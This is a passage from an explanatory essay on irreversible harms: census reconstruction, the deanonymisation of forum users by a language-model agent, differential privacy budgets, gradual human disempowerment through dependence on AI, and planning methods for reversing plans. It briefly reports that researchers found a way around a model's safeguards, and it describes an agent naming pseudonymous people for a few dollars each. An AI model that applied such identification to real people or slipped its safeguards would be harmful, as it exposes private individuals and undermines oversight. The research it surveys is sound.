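Reconstructed records have no names, so an attacker would need names, addresses, ages and sexes from another source to learn something about a particular person. The Bureau had also swapped some households between places to protect them. Even without the reconstruction, an attacker could often guess people's race correctly from that of their neighbours. The strongest result therefore concerns 3.4 million people for whom that guess would always be wrong, because their race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. For these people, the reconstruction was right 95% of the time.

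*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) criticises the matching as random and notes that the researchers didn't try to group people into households. That limits what this attack could reveal, but it doesn't explain away the 95%.

### Language models and scattered text

These attacks needed data in tables, but most of what people reveal online is in prose, such as a remark about a commute in one post and a complaint about a thesis in another. Connecting such remarks could take an investigator hours, so most people who wrote under a pseudonym could assume that nobody would bother.

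Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models had changed this. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and removed the details that identified them directly. An AI agent with web access then correctly named 226 of them (67%), gave a wrong name for 25, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so an attacker could try 10,000 accounts for at most about $40,000.

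These users were probably easier to identify than most, because people who publicly link their accounts have little reason to hide. On a harder task, linking Reddit users across different film communities, the researchers' method found only 2.8% of the matches when they required 99% of its answers to be right, and an older technique found none. Most of these matching tests also assumed that every account had a match.

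Another test used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with parts redacted to protect the scientists' identities. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 who had discussed their past research, and the researchers judged that nine of the names were right, although they couldn't be certain.

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mainly make identification cheaper, since a skilled investigator could use the same clues. But that alone can make old disclosures dangerous. Someone who wrote 500 posts over ten years may have been right, when writing each one, to think nobody would piece them together. Deleting the posts now wouldn't remove other people's copies. Models have improved considerably since February 2026, so today's best systems would probably exceed these success rates.

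### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much a release can reveal about any one person, whatever else the reader knows. It usually works by adding random noise.

Let D be the clinic's data and D′ the same data with Anna's record changed. A method of publishing is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

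P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

Here e is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. In the simplest version, δ is zero. If ε is then 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so Anna's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

The clinic can achieve this for a count by adding noise that moves the figure by an average of 10. It might then publish 33 one week and 55 the next, and the neighbour would learn almost nothing about Anna. The figures would also be nearly useless for planning the clinic's work, though the same noise would hardly matter in a national count of 100,000.

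Noise protects less when there are many releases. If the clinic published the same count 100 times with fresh noise, a reader who averaged the figures would typically be off by only about 1. Each release alone would be as safe as before, so the clinic has to keep track of how much all the releases reveal together.

### Adding up the losses

Each release can multiply the odds of a guess about Anna by at most e^ε. After k releases, the odds can therefore grow by at most e^(kε), which gives the rule known as basic composition:

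total ε ≤ k × ε

For 100 releases at 0.1 each, the total is at most 10.

This assumes that every release points as strongly as possible towards the truth. In practice, noise makes many releases point the wrong way, so the evidence partly cancels, as the walker's errors did on the foggy moor. Advanced composition takes this into account. In return for a small extra chance of failure δ, it gives

total ε ≤ ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

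The first term comes from the random movement and grows only with the square root of k. The second comes from the slight average drift towards the truth. For the same 100 releases and a failure chance of one in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.82 and the bound is

0.1 × √(2 × 100 × 13.82) + 100 × 0.1 × 0.105 ≈ 5.26 + 1.05 ≈ 6.3

With these settings, basic composition gives the lower bound for up to 34 releases, and advanced composition does better from the 35th.

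To see what these totals allow, suppose the neighbour starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that Anna has HIV.

| Total ε | Most the odds can grow | Highest the 1% can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 6.3 | About 550 times | 85% |
| 10 | About 22,000 times | 99.6% |

A total of 6.3 is much better than 10 but still a weak guarantee. These figures are upper limits, and a real neighbour might learn far less.

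A privacy budget caps the total privacy loss. Under basic composition, a budget of 1 would let the clinic publish ten figures at 0.1 each, or a hundred at 0.01 each with ten times as much noise. It would then have to stop publishing from those records. Taking a figure down would not restore any of the budget, because readers may have kept it. The clinic therefore has to decide in advance which figures matter most. A similar cap could limit other kinds of loss.

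A budget protects people only if it is small and stays fixed. If the clinic gave itself a new budget of 1 every year for the same records, the total could reach 10 after a decade. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census and set a total ε of 17.14 for people's records in the data used to draw electoral districts. That limit alone would let the odds grow by a factor of about 28 million. Better evidence of protection than the formal limit comes from a test by Abowd and colleagues, who found that the new system defeated their attack while keeping the data accurate enough for drawing districts.

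### When somebody else publishes

The clinic's budget covers only what the clinic publishes. If ten organisations hold data about Anna and each has a budget of 1, the total can reach 10 even if each keeps to its limit. They could share one budget, but they would have to agree how to divide it, and any organisation outside the agreement could still publish what it liked.

A release without differential privacy is worse, because it has no ε to add to the total. If a local charity publishes exact weekly counts of people with HIV, the neighbour may be able to repeat the original comparison with those counts, however much noise the clinic adds to its own.

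The clinic's promise still holds, but it limits only what the clinic's figures add to what the neighbour already knows. If other sources have raised the neighbour's suspicion to 60%, figures published with a budget of 1 could raise it to at most 80%. Without those figures, it would stay at 60%.

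## Growing dependence on AI systems

A firm that uses an AI system to sort its invoices can go back to a clerk next month, and so can thousands of other firms. But nobody decides how much of the economy should run without people, just as nobody controlled how much data about Anna was released in total.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such choices could permanently end people's influence over the institutions that govern their lives. This could happen even if AI abilities improved only gradually and every system did exactly what its owner asked.

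### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions mostly serve people. First, people put deliberate pressure on them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so an institution that treats people badly weakens itself. They think the second reason is easy to underestimate because no society has ever had institutions that didn't need people.

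In America, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, workers lose that money unless someone redistributes it. A firm that insists on human review of every decision may lose to faster rivals. Firms and students may also stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it, which makes the replacement come sooner. People could still get richer meanwhile, so they might not notice that their influence is declining.

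Culture has also depended on people. A belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write and recommend material themselves, so an idea may spread because it suits those systems. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney as an early example. It was a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in a Microsoft chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

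States need people partly for the taxes they pay. Suppose taxes on wages supply £80 of every £100 a government raises. If it lets its schools decay, it will eventually run short of money. If taxes on wages supply only £10 and taxes on AI companies' profits supply the rest, it can neglect the schools and lose much less revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their citizens. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders in a way that automated forces might not.

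### When one remedy weakens another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy, or voters to correct the state, can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their work. If the government also restricts manipulative AI media, it gains power over what citizens see. Giving citizens more direct votes would restrain the government, but would also reward anyone who can use AI to sway opinion. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money lobbying against all these measures.

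Parliament could repeal any one of these measures, so each would pass a test of whether it is reversible on its own. But together they could leave voters with less independent income and information when deciding whether to repeal them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people could come to need AI more, while Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe institutions that need people less. In the scenario, AI first writes emails and handles administration, then runs departments and supply chains. Business becomes so fast and complicated that managers need more AI to keep up. Workers lose the skills to take over again, until switching off the AI would be like switching off the power grid. Governments face similar pressure, since an army without AI might lose to one that has it. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that each decision along the way can look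 small and sensible. They do not measure how far this has gone.

Replacing staff with AI could become hard to reverse even if the early steps are each easy to undo. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims assessors and replaces ten of them with AI each year, and an experienced assessor can train one newcomer a year. After each of the first nine steps, the insurer could undo that step within a year, because at least ten assessors would remain to train ten newcomers. But after eight years only 20 assessors would be left, and returning to 100 would take three years, growing from 20 to 40, then 80, then 100. After nine years it would take four. After the tenth step, the insurer would have no assessors left to train newcomers and would have to persuade former staff to return.

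If customers would tolerate a year of delays, the insurer can switch back until the sixth year, when the number of assessors drops below 50.

### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of how societies respond to technology, because they include only feedback that strengthens the trend. People also form movements and countermovements, some resist because they feel pushed, and countries adopt technology at different speeds, so the path could branch or reverse. In a historian's comparison that Jedlička borrows, a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. This is only partly reassuring, because Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

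The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether institutions would correct one another, but they give no rates or thresholds, so nobody can calculate how strong a backlash would have to be to succeed. They could reply that a backlash works through strikes, votes and boycotts, which they expect to lose force. If so, resistance is most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need people.

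Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to supply the missing numbers. The model tracks an institution's capacity to question and change the decisions of very advanced AI:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

Sahoo models an institution that delegates decisions to AI. If it delegates all of them and never uses its own capacity, that capacity falls by 17% a year, and half of it is gone in about four years. In the simulation, the institution passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

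However, capacity cannot grow in this equation, even if the institution hires and trains people, so the assumptions largely guarantee the decline. The rates come mostly from research on outsourcing, privatisation and forgetting. With Sahoo's alternative rates, the point of no return falls anywhere between 8 and 50 years. The model is useful for identifying what researchers would need to measure, but it is not evidence that the decline is happening.

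### Would the loss be permanent?

Even a large loss of influence might be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore ask for separate arguments that delegation would weaken people's influence and then that every realistic way of restoring it would disappear. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or replace the decision-maker. Even a long failure to recover influence would not prove that recovery was impossible.

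Sienicki and Sienicki use Q for the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence if a given hazardous process occurs. It follows that

chance of permanent loss through the process = chance of the process × (1 − Q)

If the process has a 40% chance of occurring and Q is 90%, the chance of permanent loss is 4%. These numbers are only illustrative, but an argument that people will hand over a great deal to AI supports only the 40% figure and gives no evidence about Q.

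Kulveit and colleagues offer the start of an argument for permanence. Harmful regimes have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs, partly because they relied on people to keep running. If institutions no longer need people, this safeguard weakens. That is a good reason to think Q would be lower than history suggests, but it doesn't show that Q would be close to zero, because voters might still use their legal powers, or a rival government might see an advantage in supporting them.

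### What happened when people lost an AI system

AI use is already widespread. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Claude Fable 5, then its newest general model, as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company has told investors that 6,000 customers each spend at least $100,000 a year with it, according to an article quoted by Willison. But heavy use doesn't necessarily mean dependence, which is best measured by what happens when users lose the system. Several events in 2026 showed this to different degrees.

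| Dependence on | What a test would remove | Closest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | That model | The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June |
| One supplier | All of its models | The federal order against Anthropic in February |
| AI as such | Every AI system | A few Pentagon tasks that staff went back to doing by hand |

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to a small group of cybersecurity organisations. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some American organisations got approval to use Mythos 5 again on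 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Users could switch almost immediately. The Next Web reported that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, a significant downgrade for heavy coding work. Others tried MiniMax M3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Kilo, a company that sells access to many models, said M3 had become its users' third most popular model on one marketplace. None of these accounts estimates the total cost of the disruption.

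This was a weak test of dependence, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to dismiss staff or rebuild their work around it. They also had reason to wait, since the White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted the model back in general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). The reversal was not quite exact, because Fable 5 came back with a stricter safety filter that blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

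Later spending also suggests that customers switch easily between models. The investor Tunguz reports that Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of spending on Anthropic's models a month after its launch, and argues that buyers respond strongly to price. In July, the older Opus 4.8 had the largest share, 28%, according to billing data that Willison quotes.

### Removing a supplier

A harder test came in February, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon got six months to comply.

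Civilian agencies moved quickly away from Claude. The State Department gave staff about a week, until 6 March, to move their custom tools to another supplier, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The department's own chatbot switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called outdated. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) reported that staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could still use ChatGPT and Gemini. These agencies may have lost some quality, but they kept using AI.

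The Pentagon had fewer alternatives because, until shortly before the order, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work. Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said the leadership was alarmed to find itself "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

Estimates of how long replacing Claude would take varied widely. A source close to the defence contractor Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But Capacity reported that users expected replacement to take up to 18 months, because they would also have to retrain tools, rebuild connections and retest systems that relied on Claude. Both could be right, since installing a new model is only a small part of replacing the old one. Anthropic had won its defence contract only eight months earlier, so removing Claude could take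 more than twice as long as the Pentagon had spent integrating it under that contract.

These estimates may be too high. Air Force Times (2026) found that some military users were stalling and others were preparing to return to Claude, because they expected the dispute to end. People who dislike an order have a reason to describe it as difficult. Security rules also cause much of the delay, and they could slow the replacement of ordinary software on a classified network too.

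The only evidence here about working without AI comes from Circlo, which reported that staff had gone back to analysing some large datasets by hand in Excel. A contractor's chief executive complained about the lost productivity. The report doesn't give the number of tasks involved, but the staff evidently still knew how to do them.

The episode partly supports Jedlička, since a government reversed the adoption of an AI system for political reasons and against the wishes of many users. But the government wanted to use AI with fewer restrictions, so this was hardly a revolt against AI.

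### Easy switching can hide dependence

A customer who can choose among five AI suppliers can switch from any one of them to another, but may be unable to give up all five.

Good backup AI suppliers can make it easier for a company to give up its ability to work without AI. After the June withdrawal, Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* advised companies to pay for backup options and prepare to switch quickly. This is sensible protection against losing one supplier, but an insurer with three interchangeable AI suppliers might feel safer dismissing its last human assessors. It would then have no fallback if a law, a cyberattack or a shared fault affected all three.

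The cases from 2026 suggest that organisations can still undo most individual steps. They provide very little evidence about whether an organisation could undo all its steps, because almost every organisation replaced one AI system with another. An organisation could find out by switching off every AI system for a week each year and recording how much work its staff complete and how many mistakes they make. If the results got worse every year, its dependence would be growing, even if it could change suppliers quickly.

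Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These measures could show that people have lost influence, but not whether they could regain it. If a government ordered a return to human decision-making, provided money and several years to achieve it, and still failed, that would be stronger evidence of lock-in. Similar failures in many countries would be much stronger evidence of permanence than a rise in AI use.

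Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI recommendations. A fall in challenges could mean that staff have lost the ability to spot mistakes, or that the AI makes fewer. To tell the difference, a manager could plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the staff catch.

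## Assessing the reversibility of a whole plan

An organisation can test whether it still works without its AI systems by switching them off for a week, but by then it may already have lost the ability. A planner would rather know before the first step whether the whole plan can be reversed. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal, have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. Database engineers and financial regulators have worked on related problems.

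### Reverse plans

A reverse plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the state after a plan back to the state before it. In *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber give the example of a robot that can carry a block, which always works, or throw it, in which case it may land anywhere. Suppose the robot throws a block, carries it somewhere, then throws and carries it again. Undoing these moves one at a time would take four more moves, but the robot can return the block to where it started with a single carry. Adding up the effort of undoing each step may therefore overestimate the effort of reversing the whole plan.

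The definition also requires that the reverse plan always lead back to the starting state, whatever state the robot started in and wherever the block landed.

Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) point out in *Undoing the effects of action sequences* that the state to return to is generally unknown, unlike the destination when planning a journey. One reason is that they want recipes that can be prepared before anyone knows where the robot will be. Another is that an action can erase the evidence of what came before. If a shop assistant sets the price of a jacket to £40, the shop looks the same afterwards whether the old price was £50 or £60, so no fixed recipe can restore the old price in both cases. Writing down the old price first would solve the problem.

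An action is universally reversible if, whatever state someone takes it in, they can get back to that state. It is uniformly reversible if the same reverse plan works for all the states under consideration. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) illustrates this with a truck on one-way roads. Suppose the roads run from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. The driver can always undo the trip from A to B by driving through C back to A, so the trip is both universally and uniformly reversible.

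Now suppose that each town has one parking place, and a truck can enter only if that place is free. The truck can't take the route home while another truck is parked at C. A planner who left parking out of the description would still class the trip as reversible, even on days when C is occupied.

Chrpa and colleagues also proved that if an action changes only things it first checks, and one reverse plan works in every state, then there is a reverse plan that involves nothing beyond what the action involved. This result is useful outside planning software, because a reversal that needs anything more is conditional. In the billing project, ending the old licence took only a letter from the firm, but getting it back also required a vendor that still sold it. That reversal was conditional from the start, and the manager could have recorded the condition.

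Daum, Torralba and colleagues, in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, proved a formal version of the argument about shoes and socks. Someone can return to the start from every state they might reach if and only if they can undo every action they could take in any of those states. Like that argument, the proof assumes that ways back never expire and that it doesn't matter how much money or effort they take.

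Daum and colleagues also tested for a weaker property that is often enough. An action is rectifiable if it is always possible to return to a state at least as good as the earlier one. In a standard test problem, rewinding a film also marks it as rewound, and no action removes the mark. Nobody can restore the earlier state exactly, but the extra mark does no harm.

### How hard is it to find a way back?

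A description with 40 yes-or-no facts allows 2^40 states, or about 1.1 trillion. Even checking a proposed reverse plan is difficult in general, because the plan has to work for every state in which the original actions were possible.

In *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, Med, Morak and colleagues studied how hard it is to determine whether actions with uncertain outcomes can be reversed. Deciding whether recovery is possible is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Deciding whether recovery is guaranteed is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst cases the time needed provably grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the description. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some questions about general action templates, such as "drive any truck between any two towns", are undecidable, meaning that no program can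 answer them correctly in every case.

These results concern the worst cases, and many practical cases are easier. Daum and colleagues' method often worked on standard test problems and on a cloud-management application, though it had difficulty scaling to some of the larger problems.

Eiter and colleagues suggest doing the hard computation in advance. One program builds a library of reverse plans for single actions and short sequences, and records the condition under which each works. When something goes wrong, a second program starts from the present state and combines suitable entries. After steps A, B and C, it might undo C and then A and B together. If the condition for that combination doesn't hold, it might still be able to undo B and C together and then A. If the library contains a working combination, the program finds it in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially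 as plans get longer.

POLAR's catalogue of tool calls is similar, except that a person writes it. Both need revising whenever a tool or a supplier's terms change.

### Reversal budgets

Being able to undo an action is of little use if doing so costs more than anyone will spend. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* therefore gives each action a cost and defines two budgets for undoing an action with several possible outcomes.

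An action is weakly reversible if, from every outcome, at least one route back might succeed. It is strongly reversible if some policy, a rule for what to do in each state, is sure to lead back eventually. The budgets are

weak budget = the cheapest successful return from the worst outcome

strong budget = the most that a guaranteed return could cost, using the best policy

An action is k-bounded if the relevant budget is at most k. An agent could then act alone when the strong budget is small, and ask a person when it is large or when no limit exists.

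The paper's example is a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Suppose the agent has placed an order and needs to get the item back into its cart. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and adds it to the cart, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent must return the item first, so the total is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The weak budget is therefore 12.

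But adding an item can fail because the shop has just run out, which sends the agent back to searching. If every repeated attempt has some chance of success, the agent will eventually recover the item, but there is no upper limit on how many attempts it may need.

A planner who knew the odds could say more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected cost after shipping is

10 + 2/p

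If p is one half, the average is 14, and there is about a 3% chance of spending more than 20. The paper leaves out probabilities because the kind of planning model it uses doesn't include them. If the shop permanently stops selling the item, even eventual success is no longer guaranteed.

The researchers applied their method to 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. The table shows the results with every action costing 1.

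| What the method established | Actions |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed recovery within a fixed cost | 383 |
| Guaranteed recovery, but with no cost limit found | 506 |
| Possible recovery, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| No recovery from any state | 158 |
| Nothing either way | 813 |

These proportions shouldn't be taken as typical of real work, since 504 of the 506 actions without a cost limit came from a single problem about air travel. Earlier researchers had correctly classed those 504 as strongly reversible, but that label didn't show that the cost of reversing them was unlimited. The method also considered only routes back that stayed within the facts the action had checked. Other routes may have a lower cost, so the fixed costs it found are upper limits.

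The same paper proves theorems about merging recovery policies, which would be easy to misapply to a whole plan because they combine different ways of undoing one action from different starting states. Suppose a firm can undo a price change for £3,000 in summer and £5,000 in winter. With both methods available, it can undo the change at any time of year for at most £5,000, the larger of the two costs, because it only ever needs one method.

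Successive actions are different because the firm may have to undo all of them. If it makes a summer change and then a winter change, and must reverse each separately, the total is £8,000. For a plan of n steps whose reversals cost at most k_1 to k_n, and don't interfere with one another, the limit is

k_1 + k_2 + ... + k_n

The true figure may be lower than this sum if there is a shortcut like the robot's. Using the largest k instead of the sum would repeat the mistake of scoring a sequence by its least reversible step.

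### Going back partway through

Some methods deal with plans that fail or change while running. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a database operation that is long enough to hold up other users' operations into a saga, a sequence of shorter transactions between which others can do their own work. The database system guarantees that it will either finish all the transactions or run compensating transactions to make up for those it completed.

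A travel booking system could work this way. If it books a flight and a hotel but finds no hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Until it does, other people can see the bookings and act on them. Someone who wanted the last hotel room may have gone elsewhere, and the cancellation won't bring them back. The guarantee also ends when the last transaction succeeds, so it would not help the billing firm, which discovered its problem a year later.

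STRATUS, a system of AI agents introduced in 2025 for repairing cloud services, applies a similar idea to repairs that may do harm. If an attempted repair leaves the service in a worse condition, the system undoes it and tries something else. When every accepted attempt leaves the service no worse on some measure, the whole sequence can't make it worse on that measure either. This is an advantage over judging steps by whether someone could undo them. But this check misses harms that the measure omits, and a service can keep improving while becoming harder to return to its old design.

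*Revisable by Design* concerns AI agents whose users change the instructions partway through a task. It sorts their actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable ones have an acceptable remedy, and irreversible ones have neither.

When new instructions arrive, the agent searches its record for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them. It goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed, and replans. In one run, a user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal. The agent kept its eight earlier steps, compensated for the proposal and replanned the rest.

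The researchers tested this rule on simulated tasks, with 144 runs for each method in the table. A separate copy of the agent's AI model scored the quality of the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Actions wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
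| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

The first two methods did not clearly differ in quality. The first wasted far fewer actions but processed about 17% more text. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, going back to the earliest conflict scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change, which scored 2.08.

The design of the test also made low waste almost inevitable. The new instructions always contradicted the first compensable or irreversible action and arrived immediately after it, so the agent rarely had more than one action to discard. In a further test with a scripted stand-in for the AI model, the waste rose to 2.10 actions when the change came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, compared with 7.67 for starting again.

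### When an action changes class

A more serious weakness is that the four classes are assigned to tools, and an action's class never changes. Suppose an agent orders 100 chairs at nine o'clock. Until noon it can cancel for £20, so the order is compensable. By the next day the chairs have arrived and the office has thrown out its old ones. The order is still marked "compensable" in the agent's record, but the agent can no longer cancel it for £20.

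Even a reversible action can become harder to reverse over time. An agent can safely delete a file a minute after creating it, but a month later three departments may be using the file every day, and deleting it would disrupt their work. The earliest-conflict rule would skip this action because it checks only for compensable and irreversible ones. Waghmare and Sufi had the same problem when a colleague's later commit changed what their standard undo command did.

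Daum and colleagues describe how reversibility also depends on context in cloud management. Resizing a virtual server may require stopping and restarting it, which can overwrite settings that the administrator cannot restore. Whether the operation is reversible depends on the server's settings at the time as well as on the command.

The proof behind the earliest-conflict rule also assumes that undoing more steps never costs less than undoing fewer. Suppose an agent has booked a hotel, a car and a tour, in that order, and new instructions rule out the car. Cancelling the car and the tour separately costs £80, but cancelling the whole package costs £50. If the agent can rebook the hotel at no extra cost, it should cancel the whole package, which the rule doesn't allow. The paper acknowledges that such discounts would break the assumption, and reports that its simulated tools had none.

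The classes are still useful as a first guess. Before relying on one, an agent or its supervisor should recheck it against the current state, including who has used the result and which deadlines have passed.

### Exit plans and rehearsals

Organisations rarely have a complete list of the actions open to them, so their methods are less exact. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires a firm that relies on an outside computer service for a critical or important function to have a documented plan for leaving that service. In the plan, the firm must identify alternatives and explain how it would move its data to another supplier or back in-house. It must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

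Before signing a contract, the firm must also consider whether the contract would make it depend on a supplier that is hard to replace, or would add to several contracts it already has with the same supplier. This is a step towards judging a sequence, because the firm assesses the new contract together with the earlier ones.

The value of an exit plan depends on how the firm tests it. Managers who read through it in a meeting may notice an out-of-date telephone number, but they won't discover that nobody remembers how to bill two blocks of flats that share a meter. The firm has to run part of the old process to find that out.

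Suppose the billing firm gives its former clerks 200 randomly chosen accounts every quarter and asks them to produce the bills with the old program. If the clerks have forgotten how to handle 1% of accounts, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If they have forgotten only 0.1%, the chance is 18%, so the firm should add the accounts it already knows are awkward. The exercise would also show that the old database has no fields for the newer tariffs.

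A rehearsal is most convincing when it includes the whole return, as in the trial migrations that IBM and its unnamed client rolled back. The European rules on exit plans concern outside suppliers, so a firm could follow them fully and still become unable to return because its own clerks had left.

### The billing plan again

We can combine these methods to assess the five-step billing plan. Suppose the new system cost £500,000 and the directors decide in January that they would pay up to £250,000 to return to the old process. The figures in the table are invented, and costs are in thousands of pounds.

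| Step | Undoing it when taken | Full return just after it | Undoing it a year after the last step | Exits left just after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run both systems | 1 | 1 | 350 | The old process still bills everyone |
| 2. Send new customers to the new system | 5 | 6 | 150 | The old process still bills most customers |
| 3. Move existing customers | 40 | 50 | 400 | Old program, database and all six clerks |
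| 4. Reassign the clerks | 10 | 110 | 200 | Old program and database, with clerks on recall |
| 5. End the old licence | 60 | 280 | 700 | Repurchase from the vendor, with clerks on recall |
| Total | 116 | | 1,800 | |

The manager's stepwise check used only the first column, where every figure is far below the £250,000 limit. Those figures add up to £116,000, less than half the limit, so a running total of the original estimates would not have revealed the problem either.

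The second column shows what a full return would cost at each point. By December it is £280,000, which is £164,000 more than the sum of the original estimates. The extra is £90,000 for reconnecting the accounts department, £40,000 for retraining the clerks and £34,000 for loading the latest changes into the old database. These costs built up between steps, as other people began to use the new system, so nobody chose them when approving a step.

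A year later, a full return costs £1.8 million. Undoing the first step, which once meant switching off a machine, now means disconnecting the new system from three departments. The firm cannot repurchase the program, so it would have to commission another.

A forecast is most useful just before the fifth step, when it would show the directors that ending the licence takes the full return over their limit. They might then sensibly postpone the step, negotiate a right to buy the program back, or decide that the savings justify giving up the old process.

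### A procedure for judging a plan

The same approach would work for other plans, whether a person or an AI agent carries them out. It has five parts.

1. Before the first step, the planner fixes the starting baseline and the most that anyone would pay to return to it. The baseline should describe an ability worth keeping, such as sending accurate bills to 40,000 households without the new system. An exact copy of January's database would soon be useless, because customers move and tariffs change whatever the firm does.
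2. The planner lists the exits and what each one relies on. "Buy the licence again" relies on the vendor, and "recall the clerks" relies on their staying at the firm and remembering the work. Any step that removes an exit, or weakens something that an exit relies on, needs a closer look.
3. Somebody keeps a running total of what a full return would cost now. The total should allow for shortcuts, shared resources and anything that has started to rely on an earlier step.
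4. After each step, the team re-tests part of the return and corrects the total. It continues at regular intervals after the last step, since the largest increase in the billing plan came in the year when the firm took no steps at all.
5. For each exit, the planner names who can use it and until when. That person needs the authority, the money and the access. The billing manager could recall clerks from another department, but only the vendor could sell the old program.

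If the forecast cost of a full return to the starting point exceeds the limit, someone responsible for the whole plan makes the decision. Unlike a stopping rule, which ends a project that is going badly, this rule applies even when a plan is going very well, because the plan can still become irreversible.

Not every plan needs this much work. Someone rearranging a bookshelf can skip all five parts. For an agent that takes thousands of small actions, a program could update the total automatically and alert a person only when an exit is about to close or the total nears the limit.

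### Where the procedure can fail

Nobody can search every possible way back from a large plan, so the list of ways back will be incomplete. Missing one makes the plan look less reversible than it is, and the planner may keep an expensive old system unnecessarily. In one of Eiter and colleagues' examples, a puppy can go into the water, but the description contains no action for taking it out. A program that relied on this description would classify putting the puppy in the water as irreversible.

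Missing facts cause the opposite mistake, as in the example of the parking places. A team can catch some of these omissions by rehearsing the return, but only those that affect the part it rehearses.

Other people can remove a way to reverse a plan without telling anyone, but a contract can help guard against this. The billing firm might pay the vendor £15,000 for the right to buy the old licence at its present price at any time in the next two years. That would protect the firm if the vendor changed its catalogue, but not if the vendor went bankrupt.

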